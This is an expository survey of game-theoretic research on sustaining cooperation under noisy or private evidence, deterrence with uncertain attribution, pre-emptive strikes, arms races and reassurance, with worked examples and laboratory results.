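With perfect evidence (ε = 0 and η = 1) and certain punishment, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/2, the error-free threshold for grim trigger. The false-alarm rate ε counts twice because false alarms make a bad signal weaker evidence of cheating and also shorten the cooperation that a cheat stands to lose. At these payoffs, cooperation requires a bad signal to be more than twice as likely after cheating as after honest play. If the signal is wrong equally often in both directions, η = 1 − ε and η − 2ε equals 1 − 3ε. Once the error rate reaches one third, players cannot sustain cooperation however patient they are, even though a signal that is right two times out of three still carries some information.

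Now take δ = 0.9 and a signal that is wrong 10% of the time. Players who punish every bad signal deter cheating with plenty to spare, but their cooperation lasts only ten rounds on average and they earn about 2.05 points a round. The smallest φ that satisfies the condition is 0.1/(0.9 × 0.7), or about 16%. At that rate, cooperation lasts 63 rounds on average and the players earn 2.75. The same calculation for other error rates, still with δ = 0.9, gives:

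| Signal wrong | Payoff if every bad signal brings punishment | Smallest share of bad signals to punish | Payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.83 | 11% | 2.98 |
| 5% | 2.38 | 13% | 2.89 |
| 10% | 2.05 | 16% | 2.75 |
| 20% | 1.71 | 28% | 2.33 |
| 30% | no cooperation | no share is enough | 1.00 |

The best punishment is the mildest one that still deters cheating. Since nobody cheats at that level, a harsher punishment would only do more harm to innocent players. Generous tit-for-tat has a similar limit, but here the players also start and stop punishing together.

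The agents can also deter cheating in the 10% case without a lottery if both defect for two rounds after every bad signal and then start over. This gives 2.71 points. A single round of defection isn't enough to deter cheating.

At the smallest effective φ, the average payoff is 3 − 2ε/(η − ε), which does not depend on δ, so patience does not reduce the loss from punishment. More patient players can punish less often, but they lose more from a permanent punishment, and the two effects cancel. With δ = 0.99, they need to punish only 1.4% of bad signals, but their average payoff is still 2.75.

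Some of this loss arises because the punishment hurts both players. If the signal carries some information about who cheated, the suspect can lose points while the other player gains them, as in contrite tit-for-tat. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved that sufficiently patient players can then approach full cooperation if the public information is rich enough. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) starts from this result.

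Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, worked out the general theory. They treat an equilibrium as a current move plus a promised value for the rest of the game after each possible signal. A promise is credible only if some equilibrium delivers that value. They call a set of payoffs self-generating if players can support every payoff in it with a current move and promises taken from the same set. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff, so equilibrium payoffs can be found by analyzing one round instead of searching through strategies for the whole game.

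Under the "bang-bang" result, players need only the most extreme promises about future play, which in the simple model are a return to full cooperation and permanent defection. This matters when some bad signals are stronger evidence of cheating than others. Suppose the bad signals in the 10% case are of two sorts. Strong ones appear 2% of the time under honest play and 50% of the time after cheating, while faint ones appear 8% and 40% of the time. Players who ignore the faint signals and punish about a quarter of the strong ones earn 2.92 points, against 2.75 if they treat all bad signals alike. The "mildest" punishment, meaning the one that loses players the fewest points in total, may therefore be rare but severe.

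The arrangement is most fragile just after a bad signal. Both players know that neither cheated, and both would gain by cancelling the punishment and starting again. If they can agree to do that every time, the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating. The model works only if the players can't or won't agree to cancel the punishment.

In the laboratory, people cooperate more than this theory allows when evidence of cheating is poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, found that subjects' payoffs fell as a public signal became noisier. Subjects earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise but exceeded it when there was a lot, so some must have kept cooperating when cheating would have earned them more.

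*Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) reports an experiment with 136 subjects in which each player's move produced a public signal that was wrong 20% of the time. In one group, the errors were independent. In the other, two players who made the same move always produced the same signal, so different signals proved that one player had defected. Subjects in this second group could choose to punish only when the signals differed. Two cooperators would then never trigger punishment, but a lone defector would escape detection in 32% of rounds. With a 0.8 chance of another round, cooperation was an equilibrium for the second group but narrowly failed to be one for the first.

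More than half of the subjects in the second group used strategies that depended on whether the signals matched, most often a grim trigger. Yet they cooperated no more than the subjects with independent signals. Their triggers often led to permanent defection, while the subjects with independent signals left many bad signals unpunished.

### When each player has its own evidence

A shared draw or a price war of fixed length works because the players agree that a bad signal has appeared. When signals are private, the players lose that agreement. Suppose two players both intend to use grim trigger, each misreads the other 10% of the time, and one sees a bad signal after the first round. Grim trigger always cooperates in the first round, so the signal must be false. The partner has probably seen a good signal and intends to keep cooperating. Retaliation would raise the chance that the partner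 sees a bad signal from 10% to 90%, and would probably end cooperation for good. A patient player therefore does better by ignoring the signal. But the partner can reason the same way, and if both ignore bad signals, either can cheat without being punished.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) make this argument in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* and explain that any equilibrium with some cooperation must therefore involve randomising. For example, each player can choose at random, at the start, between grim trigger and always-defect. A bad signal is then evidence that the partner chose always-defect, so retaliation can be a best reply.

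In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ely and Välimäki (1999) proved that patient players with accurate enough private signals can reach any feasible payoff that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Their strategies are of a kind that Ely, Hörner and Olszewski later called belief-free. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other has seen, so neither has to work out what the other believes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player achieves this by making the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

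The arithmetic is easiest in the game that Aoyagi and colleagues ran in their laboratory. Mutual cooperation pays each player 42.2 points on average and mutual defection 19.8. Defecting gains a player 8 points whatever its partner does, and a partner's cooperation is worth 30.4. Signals are wrong 10% of the time, and δ is 0.9. Suppose that a player cooperates with probability p after a good signal and q after a bad one. A partner who defects gains 8 points now but lowers the chance of a good signal from 90% to 10%. It is then less likely to receive cooperation in the next round, by 0.8(p − q). The partner is indifferent when

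8 = 0.9 × 0.8(p − q) × 30.4,

or p − q ≈ 0.37. A player can therefore always cooperate after a good signal and retaliate against 37% of bad ones. Two such players average about 41 points each, nearly as much as under full cooperation.

However, neither player has a positive reason to behave this way. An indifferent player would do equally well retaliating against every bad signal or none, but its partner would then no longer be indifferent. Equalizers, which fix a partner's payoff whatever the partner does, have the same weakness.

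*Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) proves that every belief-free equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, except permanent defection itself, gives way to always-defect, either directly or through an intermediate strategy. In the example, every strategy earns about 41 points against belief-free players. Against always-defect players, always-defect earns 19.8 points while belief-free players earn only about 14, because they keep cooperating in two-thirds of rounds, so always-defect spreads.

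Sugaya and Takahashi had shown that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the signals. Heller infers that permanent defection is the only outcome that survives both these changes and small changes in how opponents play. This doesn't rule out stable cooperation when private signals are strongly correlated, and so almost public. Heller leaves open whether independent private signals could support cooperation without communication.

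### Clear, public and private evidence in the laboratory

Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 people play the game just described. One group saw their partners' actual moves, another saw noisy public signals, and the third saw noisy private signals. Average payoffs for each pair of moves were the same in all three groups. The first two rows of the table cover the last four games of each session, when subjects were experienced.

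| | Actual moves | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a defection or bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

The group with private signals cooperated as often as the group that saw everything. This is hard to reconcile with the theory and with the drop in cooperation that Evans and Sesmero found under noisy payoffs and private signals. The two games differed in several ways. In Aoyagi and colleagues' version, cooperating gave the partner 3.8 times what it cost, so subjects had a lot to lose if they stopped cooperating.

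The subjects didn't play the simple belief-free strategy either. That strategy requires a stronger response to bad signals when signals are noisy, because a cheat is then less likely to be punished. Under it, the cooperation rate should have been 29 percentage points higher after a good signal than after a bad one when players saw actual moves, and 37 points higher when signals were noisy. The subjects instead responded less when signals were noisy. The measured gap was 35 points with actual moves, 25 with public signals and 30 with private ones.

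Many players seem to have kept a rough count of the signals instead. The most common cooperative strategy under private signals, with an estimated share of 20%, adds one point for each good signal and subtracts one for each bad signal, keeping the total between −2 and 2. It cooperates unless the total is negative. Leniency mattered a lot in this game, since two players who used grim trigger on the public signals would have kept only 37% of the gain from cooperating.

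### Evidence from a partner's dealings with others

Players who never meet twice can't retaliate against each other, but they may learn how a new partner has treated others. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) model a large population whose members meet at random and see a small sample of each partner's past moves. A few members follow fixed habits, whether or not they benefit from them. These few are enough to make earlier schemes fail, such as contagious punishment, in which anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone else.

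Heller and Mohlin found one pattern of behaviour that can survive. Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample shows no defections and defects against a partner whose sample shows two or more. If the sample shows exactly one, players defect some of the time, at a rate that balances the immediate gain from defecting against the damage to their own records.

This works only if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. With the payoffs used here, it gains 1 point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, so the condition fails. Players then have least to gain by defecting against the people with the worst records, and always-defect is the only equilibrium that remains once some members have fixed habits. Letting observers see what both sides did in each past meeting doesn't help, because that works only if the gain from cheating a cooperator is less than half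 of what the victim loses. Here the gain is 2 points and the loss is 3.

Limiting what observers see can make cooperation possible. If they see only how a partner treated people who cooperated, cooperation is possible at any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, because punishing a defector no longer counts against the punisher. Contrite tit-for-tat also doesn't count such punishment against the punisher. The finding that only defection survives assumes that players respond only to the sample they see of a partner's past behavior. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin could show only that full cooperation is impossible in such games.

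### When the culprit is unknown

Victims of a cyberattack may not know whom to suspect. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 hackers used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, and American authorities concluded that the hackers were from Russian military intelligence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses both cases to motivate a model of retaliation when the attacker's identity is uncertain.

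In each period of the model, at most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack a defender. The defender sees a noisy signal and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. An attacker gains x by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y by hitting the culprit and loses 1 − y by hitting an innocent party, so it retaliates against a suspect only if it thinks the probability of guilt is at least 1 − y.

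Earlier writers, including Edwards and colleagues in 2017, had observed that doubt about who attacked reduces the expected penalty. Baliga and colleagues show that it also makes each attacker's behaviour depend on the others'. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. As Wolitzky told MIT News, habitually blaming Russia and China for every attack would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

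Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose there is a single attacker with x = 1/3 and a defender with y = 1/2, who retaliates only if at least 50% sure that the attacker attacked. An alarm sounds after three-quarters of attacks and in a quarter of the periods without an attack. In equilibrium, the attacker randomly attacks a quarter of the time, which leaves the defender exactly 50% sure after an alarm, and the defender randomly retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

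Then the defender's analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. The defender always retaliates when they find it. But an alarm without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, because real attacks sometimes contain it. The defender responds to only a third of those alarms, and the attacker now attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

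The defender can't make itself act on the weaker alarms. Suppose it could commit itself in advance, for example through a military doctrine that penalises commanders who depart from it. Responding to slightly more than a third of the alarms without code would then make attacking unprofitable, and the attacks would stop. Before the discovery, it would have had to respond to more than two-thirds of all alarms, so with commitment the new evidence roughly halves the retaliation against an innocent party. Once the attacks stopped, all the remaining alarms would be false, but the defender would still have to respond to some of them, just as Green and Porter's firms fight price wars set off by weak demand.

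Detecting more attacks can also backfire if it makes it harder to tell who made them. In another of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of each country's attacks. Iran retaliates after either of two signals, one that usually means Israel attacked and one that can only mean Saudi Arabia did. Attacks occur in 43% of periods.

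If Iran can now detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi, the Saudi signal no longer proves that Saudi Arabia attacked. Iran therefore stops responding to it, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran loses confidence in the Israeli signal too and stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack at every opportunity, and attacks occur in 67% of periods.

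Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks without making the culprits harder to identify. A defender may do better to miss an attack than to detect it and suspect the wrong party. If the defender can commit to a policy in advance, every attacker attacks less often. Under the best such policy, the defender retaliates more after some signals but can retaliate less after the most ambiguous ones.

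In the model, an innocent country does not hit back when the defender retaliates against it by mistake, so each mistake does a fixed amount of harm and cannot start a feud. If innocent countries did hit back, acting on weak evidence would do more harm than these calculations show.

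## The case for striking first on suspicion

Forgiveness and measured punishment work only if the injured player can still act in the next round. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who trusts a cheat loses only 1 point that round, but the loss is far larger if the defection also puts the player out of the game. At 3 points a round and δ = 0.9, cooperation from the next round onwards is worth 27 points now, and a player eliminated this way loses all of it.

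Threats of retaliation weaken for a similar reason. An attacker that can disable its target need not fear tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because a disabled target cannot carry out either. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that when players' actions can end the game for good, reputation can also be useless, even to a patient player whose moves are all visible to the others.

### The reciprocal fear of attack

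Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people who distrust one another and have no government had no way to secure themselves "so reasonable as anticipation", meaning striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the argument its modern form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The strategy of conflict* (1980). In his example, a homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot, fearing that the homeowner is about to. The homeowner knows this and so has a reason to shoot first, and the burglar knows that too. Later writers call this situation a Hobbesian trap.

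In the trap, both sides prefer peace to any other outcome and attack only because they distrust each other. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) explains that a single prisoner's dilemma leaves out this fear, because each side would attack even an opponent it knew to be peaceful.

### How much suspicion is enough

Suppose two agents must each decide, at the same moment, whether to attack. The points go to the agent whose choices label the rows:

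| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | −10 |
| **Attack** | 8 | 2 |

Let p be the chance, in one agent's opinion, that the other will attack. Holding back is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p. Attacking is worth 8(1 − p) + 2p, or 8 − 6p. Attacking is better when 8 − 6p > 10 − 20p, that is, when

p > 2/(2 + 12) = 1/7, or about 14%.

An agent loses 2 by attacking a peaceful opponent and 12 by holding back against an attacker. An agent that puts the chance of attack at 15% should therefore strike, even though 17 out of 20 such strikes would hit an opponent that had no plan to attack. If the victim of a strike got −100 instead of −10, a suspicion of 2% would be enough. The best argument for striking first is that an agent can't wait for good evidence when one mistake is so much worse than the other. However, this calculation leaves out third parties, and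 *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) shows that the case for striking weakens if unseen third parties may act.

### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling wanted to know whether a small initial risk of attack could grow as each side took account of the other's fear. He rejected the approach of combining a series of probabilities: the chance that the other side wants to attack, the chance that it thinks we want to, the chance that it thinks we think it wants to, and so on. Each probability would be a separate guess, with no rule for deriving the next one.

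Schelling then gave each side a publicly known chance of attacking when it should not, for example through irrationality or an accident. With the payoffs above and a 14% chance on each side, neither side adds a deliberate attack, because the risk is just under 1/7. At 15%, both attack at once. In this version, fear either leaves the risk of war unchanged or makes war certain, with no gradual build-up in between.

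The build-up appears when agents differ in ways that others can't see. Imagine a large population in which each agent knows its own suspicion threshold but not anyone else's. Some have thresholds below zero, because they prefer a successful strike to peace. Others have thresholds above 1 and would hold back even if they were sure of an attack. If thresholds range evenly from −0.05 to 1.2, then 0.05/1.25, or 4%, of agents attack regardless. The others can work this out, so those with thresholds below 4% attack as well, which makes 7.2%, and so on:

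next share = (present share + 0.05)/1.25.

If instead the thresholds are spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.95, the next share is the current share plus 0.05. The steps in the table are steps of reasoning, which the agents can complete before anyone moves.

| Step | Attacking, thresholds up to 1.2 | Attacking, thresholds up to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 25% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
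| 20 | 20% | 100% |

In the first population, each additional percentage point of expected attacks leads another 0.8% of agents to attack, so attacks level off at 20%. In the second, it leads another 1% to attack, so attacks spread to everyone. Removing most of the agents that attack regardless of what they expect would not prevent this. If thresholds ran from −0.001 to 0.95, only about one agent in a thousand would be of this kind, and everyone would still end up attacking.

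Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove a general result of this kind. Two governments decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows only its own cost of building, c. A government loses d if it stays unarmed while the other arms, and gains a small amount μ if it alone arms. When it thinks the other will arm with probability p, it builds if

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

Governments with costs below μ arm whatever they expect the other side to do. Let F(c) be the probability that a government's cost is c or less. If F(c) × d is at least c at every possible cost, both sides are certain to arm in the only equilibrium, however small μ is. With d = 10, μ = 0.1 and costs spread evenly between 0 and 8, all governments arm, even though only about 1% would do so regardless of what they expected. Arming stops spreading to more reluctant governments if those with low costs are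 scarce enough, since the reluctant ones then have too little to fear. It also stops spreading if both sides know one government's cost and that cost is not very low.

Talk can help, even though every government, however aggressive, wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments send a conciliatory message, and those in between send a hawkish one. If both messages are hawkish, neither government arms, because each knows the other is not aggressive enough to arm regardless. If the messages differ, both arm. If both are conciliatory, only the aggressive governments arm. Peaceful governments can risk staying unarmed because the nervous governments in between, which might have armed for fear of the aggressive ones and so led the peaceful ones to arm too, have identified themselves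 by sending hawkish messages. As aggressive governments become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls towards zero.

This helps with doubts about motives. Baliga and Sjöström note that it can't fix a faulty warning system, or help when striking first is so advantageous that each side would attack a peaceful opponent. Fear doesn't always provoke attack, either. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a later model in which expecting aggression makes a player more inclined to fight if conflict does little harm and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, expecting aggression makes the player less inclined to fight.

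### Small doubts in a long relationship

Repeated interaction should make peace easier, because agents who expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose from a strike. *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) examines how far this holds when players can end the relationship and each has slightly different private information about the situation.

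*Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (Chassang, 2007) extends a result about one-off games by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Suppose each player sees the payoffs with a small error of its own. A player whose information puts it on the borderline between attacking and holding back can't tell which side of the line the other is on, so it has to treat the two as about equally likely. As the errors shrink, the only outcome left is the one where both players choose the action that scores better on average against an opponent with even odds of attacking. With the payoffs above, attacking averages 5 points against such an opponent and holding back averages 0, so both sides attack, though each is nearly certain that peace would be better for both.

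In repeated games with exit, Chassang finds, private doubts do not single out one outcome, but they do rule out some of the cooperation that full information would allow. A great deal then depends on what happens to a player who cooperates alone. The even-odds test shows why. Take the usual prisoner's dilemma and let any defection end the relationship, after which both sides earn nothing. With full information, cooperation holds if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which requires a δ of at least 0.4. The sucker's payoff S does not appear, because neither player expects to get it. At even odds, the condition is

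[3/(1 − δ) + S]/2 ≥ (5 + 1)/2.

δ must be at least 0.5 when S = 0, and at least 0.81 when a player who cooperates alone loses 10 points. With that 10-point loss and δ = 0.7, two players who have small private doubts about their situation fail the test, even though they could cooperate indefinitely if they shared the same view of it.

Past misreadings can cause such doubts. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes misperception of what an adversary did from misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about what the adversary saw or how much it now trusts you. For example, Sparta might have seen an Athenian naval build-up as a threat while Athens assumed Sparta saw nothing new in it. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) model two groups whose members remember only a noisy impression of their last encounter. Members who remember an attack are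 the most tempted to strike, whether or not the attack happened.

### Pre-emption and prevention

Pre-emption means striking because the other side seems about to strike. Baliga and Sjöström quote the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of 1914, in which each continental power thought that whoever struck first would gain a major advantage, and that waiting to learn the other's intentions could mean defeat. Prevention means striking a rival because it is growing stronger. Thucydides' explanation of the Peloponnesian War, that Athens was growing more powerful and Sparta feared it, is closer to prevention.

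Better information about the other side's present intentions can remove the reason for pre-emption but not for prevention. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. The declining side has a 70% chance of winning a war today and a 40% chance of winning one later. Fighting is therefore worth 60 to it now and 30 later, even if it knows its rival has no plans to attack. The rising side could promise it a share worth more than 60, but the promise is hard to believe because the rising side will need to offer only 30 once the balance has shifted.

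Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which one side's power rises. They saw fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could bind itself to a promise. Communication and repeated interaction also reduced them.

### First strikes in the laboratory

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed an experiment in which nobody could gain money by attacking a peaceful partner. Two strangers each started with 1,500 yen and could press a button within 60 seconds. The first to press paid 100 yen, took 1,000 yen away from the other, and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept everything. Almost half pressed. Spite explains very little of this, because only one person in 26 pressed when their partner had no working button and they had nothing to fear.

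The researchers also sorted people into groups on a trivial basis. Participants attacked members of the other group 32% of the time and members of their own 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated this test with 176 students in Japan, each of whom started with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500. The attack rate was 19.3% towards both groups.

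These attacks made sense if the chance that the other person would attack was above the suspicion threshold, which was 18% in the 2013 game and 33% in the 2017 game. Both figures assume that when two people press, each is equally likely to be faster.

| | 2013, with groups | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion threshold | 18% | 33% |
| Share who attacked | about 30% | 19% |
| Average result of attacking | about 1,265 yen | about 861 yen |
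| Average result of holding back | about 1,200 yen | about 904 yen |

In the 2013 study, anyone who had known the true attack rate would have done better to attack, and if everyone had reasoned that way, everyone would have attacked. But about 70% held back. In the 2017 study, the minority who attacked were too suspicious and lost money on average by attacking. When the threshold rose, behavior changed in the direction the theory predicts, but the spiral to universal attack didn't happen in either study. Participants in both studies interacted only once, so they couldn't learn how often others attacked.

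A longer game produced more attacks. In the first-strike game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players built up earnings over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim lost all its earnings, earned far less from then on, and could no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that as many as 80% of players struck in some conditions.

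### Taking away the advantage of going first

Much of the danger comes from the payoffs, which the two sides may be able to change. If each agent's weapons would survive an attack, the victim can always strike back, so attacking a peaceful opponent yields the mutual-attack payoff of 2 instead of 8. That change alone would raise the suspicion threshold from 14% to 8/(8 + 12), or 40%. But an agent that holds back can also retaliate, so it gets 2 instead of −10 if the other side attacks. The threshold then rises to 8/(8 + 0), or 100%, and no amount of suspicion justifies a first strike.

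Keeping the ability to retaliate can conflict with disarmament. Schelling pointed out that when two sides negotiate a limit on missiles, each has to consider how many it would have left after the other's first strike. Suppose both sides have the same number of missiles, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. The side struck first would have about 10 left if it started with 20, and about 100 if it started with 200, so the larger arsenals may be safer in this one respect.

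The 2019 experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang tested retaliation directly. In each of twelve rounds, players earned a few Australian dollars and could spend one on a "rocket". A strike cost A$1.50 and succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. A successful strike wiped out the victim's earnings and cut their future income by 90%. If both players had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both, and a weaker player who struck ruined only themselves. Purely selfish players should never arm or strike, because neither earns them anything.

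| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Half a rocket ahead, but the pair can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players could see each other's rockets, nobody struck while the two sides were equal. Seventeen pairs became unequal, and in nine of them the stronger player struck as soon as it led by one rocket. In the other twelve pairs, both players bought a rocket every round and stayed at peace, at a cost of A$12 each. Hiding the rockets also prevented most strikes, since players could no longer be sure they were stronger. Three strikes still occurred with hidden rockets, one of them an admitted mistake. Trade helped keep the peace even without a balance of arms, because a striker gave up its share of A$7 in every later round.

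Weapons that can survive an attack also give their owner time to check an alarm. Schelling observed that a warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse, and that for a given budget, guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm and did not report it. He later called this judgement a guess. The threat of retaliation can remove the reason for a deliberate first strike, but a false alarm can still lead to an accidental one.

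### Showing peaceful intent

An agent that passes up a chance to attack may show that it doesn't want to attack. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this reply to the case for striking first in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War. Restraint is convincing if peaceful players will risk more for cooperation than hostile players will.

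Under the payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), a peaceful player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while a hostile player gets 1 and 2 respectively. Either type gets −1 when the other exploits it and 0 when both defect. In a single round, a peaceful player cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be peaceful. A smaller round can come first, with stakes α times those of the main round. If t is the initial chance that the other player is peaceful, a peaceful player will risk cooperating in the small round when α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t). A hostile player that cooperates in the small round gives up an immediate gain to win trust it hopes to exploit later, which isn't worthwhile when α ≥ 2t.

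With t = 20%, a first round therefore reveals who is peaceful if its stakes are between 40% and 67% of the main stakes. With t = 5%, the range narrows to between 10% and 11%, but it never disappears. Kydd concluded that peaceful players can always find a way to reassure each other, however suspicious they are at the start.

Yoder and Haynes tested this in the laboratory. Medium stakes worked best, as predicted, but people cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and even less when they began with little trust. The reply also requires a first round that a player can lose and recover from, which two agents don't have if every encounter exposes them to a disabling blow.

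Strict reciprocity makes an opponent's restraint less informative. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows that a player who reliably rewards cooperation and punishes defection gives hostile opponents a strong reason to cooperate for the time being. Tit-for-tat may keep such an opponent cooperating, but the opponent's cooperation is then little evidence of what it would do if it could strike without reprisal.

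## Whether knowing more about the other side prevents first strikes

Critics of pre-emption regard it as a failure of reasoning, in which a frightened agent attacks an opponent it would have left alone if it had understood that opponent better. Defenders reply that an agent reasoning carefully should strike whenever it can't rule out an attack it would not survive.

Better information can make strikes rarer or more common, depending on how suspicious an agent is initially. With the payoffs from the previous section, striking is the better choice once the chance of being attacked exceeds one in seven, so an agent that puts the chance at 15% strikes every time. If it gets an intelligence report that is right 90% of the time, it holds back after a peaceful report, which lowers its estimate to 2%, and strikes after a hostile one, which raises it to 61%. It then attacks a peaceful opponent in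 8.5% of encounters instead of 85%. An agent that starts at 10% never strikes without a report, but with one it strikes in 18% of encounters, and half of those strikes hit a peaceful opponent. Both agents score more on average with the report.

This calculation takes the other side's choice as fixed, but in practice the other side is also deciding what to do, based on what it expects.

### Two simulated civilisations

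*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates two civilisations in space that reason about each other. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1 that grows along an S-shaped curve. A more advanced civilisation can see and attack over a greater distance. Each observes the other's level with random error, and can hide to look less advanced. At each step, a randomly chosen civilisation hides, attacks or does nothing.

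An attack succeeds if the target is within range and weaker than the attacker. The victim loses 1 point and starts again from nothing. Attacking can also carry a penalty, which Kuusela and Roy treat as mainly moral. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one, which places some value on the other's survival, loses 0.1 points. A strike is therefore worthwhile for a universalist only if it reduces the expected discounted loss from its own destruction by more than 0.1 points.

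The civilisations differ in how deeply they reason. A level-1 civilisation assumes that its rival acts at random. A level-2 civilisation assumes that its rival is at level 1, so it considers what the rival wants and believes. The main experiments test what a strong civilisation does when a weaker one may overtake it. Kuusela and Roy call an attack in this situation pre-emptive, but in the previous section's terms it is closer to prevention, because the weaker side cannot yet attack.

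| Cost of attacking | Strong civilisation at level 1 | Strong civilisation at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, for both sides | Always attacks | Always attacks |
| 0.1 for both, and level 2 knows this | Attacks more often the likelier it is to be overtaken | Never attacks |
| 0.1 for both, but each thinks the other is 50% likely to be selfish | Not tested | Attacks up to 23% of the time |

The second row is the best evidence that some first strikes come from poor reasoning. A rival that acts at random will sooner or later attack a weaker neighbour, so a level-1 civilisation has reason to strike before it is overtaken. A level-2 civilisation works out that the rival, once ahead, would have nothing to fear from it and would lose 0.1 by attacking it needlessly. It therefore leaves the rival alone, even when it is sure to fall behind.

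Some attacks returned when there was doubt about the rival's values. When the strong civilisation thought it at least 75% likely that the other would overtake it, it attacked between 14% and 23% of the time, depending on what it thought the other believed. Between 50% and 75%, it attacked 3% to 6% of the time, and below 50% it never did. The highest attack rates have confidence intervals of nearly 25 percentage points either way, so the true rate behind the 23% could be close to zero or almost half. The pattern is more convincing than any single rate, because attacks occurred in all eight settings above 50% and in none of the eight below.

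Doubt also made the weaker civilisation hide more often at level 2, because it could not tell whether it faced a selfish neighbour that would certainly strike or a universalist that might not. It hid between 31% and 50% of the time when it was unsure, and no more than 8% of the time when it knew that attacking was bad for both sides.

### Does deeper reasoning make the trap worse?

In Kuusela and Roy's experiments, moving from level 1 to level 2 reasoning removed attacks when each side knew the other's values. Attacks returned in the last experiment, which kept the reasoning at level 2 but made each side unsure of the other's values. That experiment had no level-1 civilisation for comparison, because one that thinks its rival acts at random has no use for beliefs about the rival's values. The results therefore don't show that higher-order reasoning causes more attacks than shallow reasoning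 would, although the paper's title suggests that it makes a Hobbesian trap worse.

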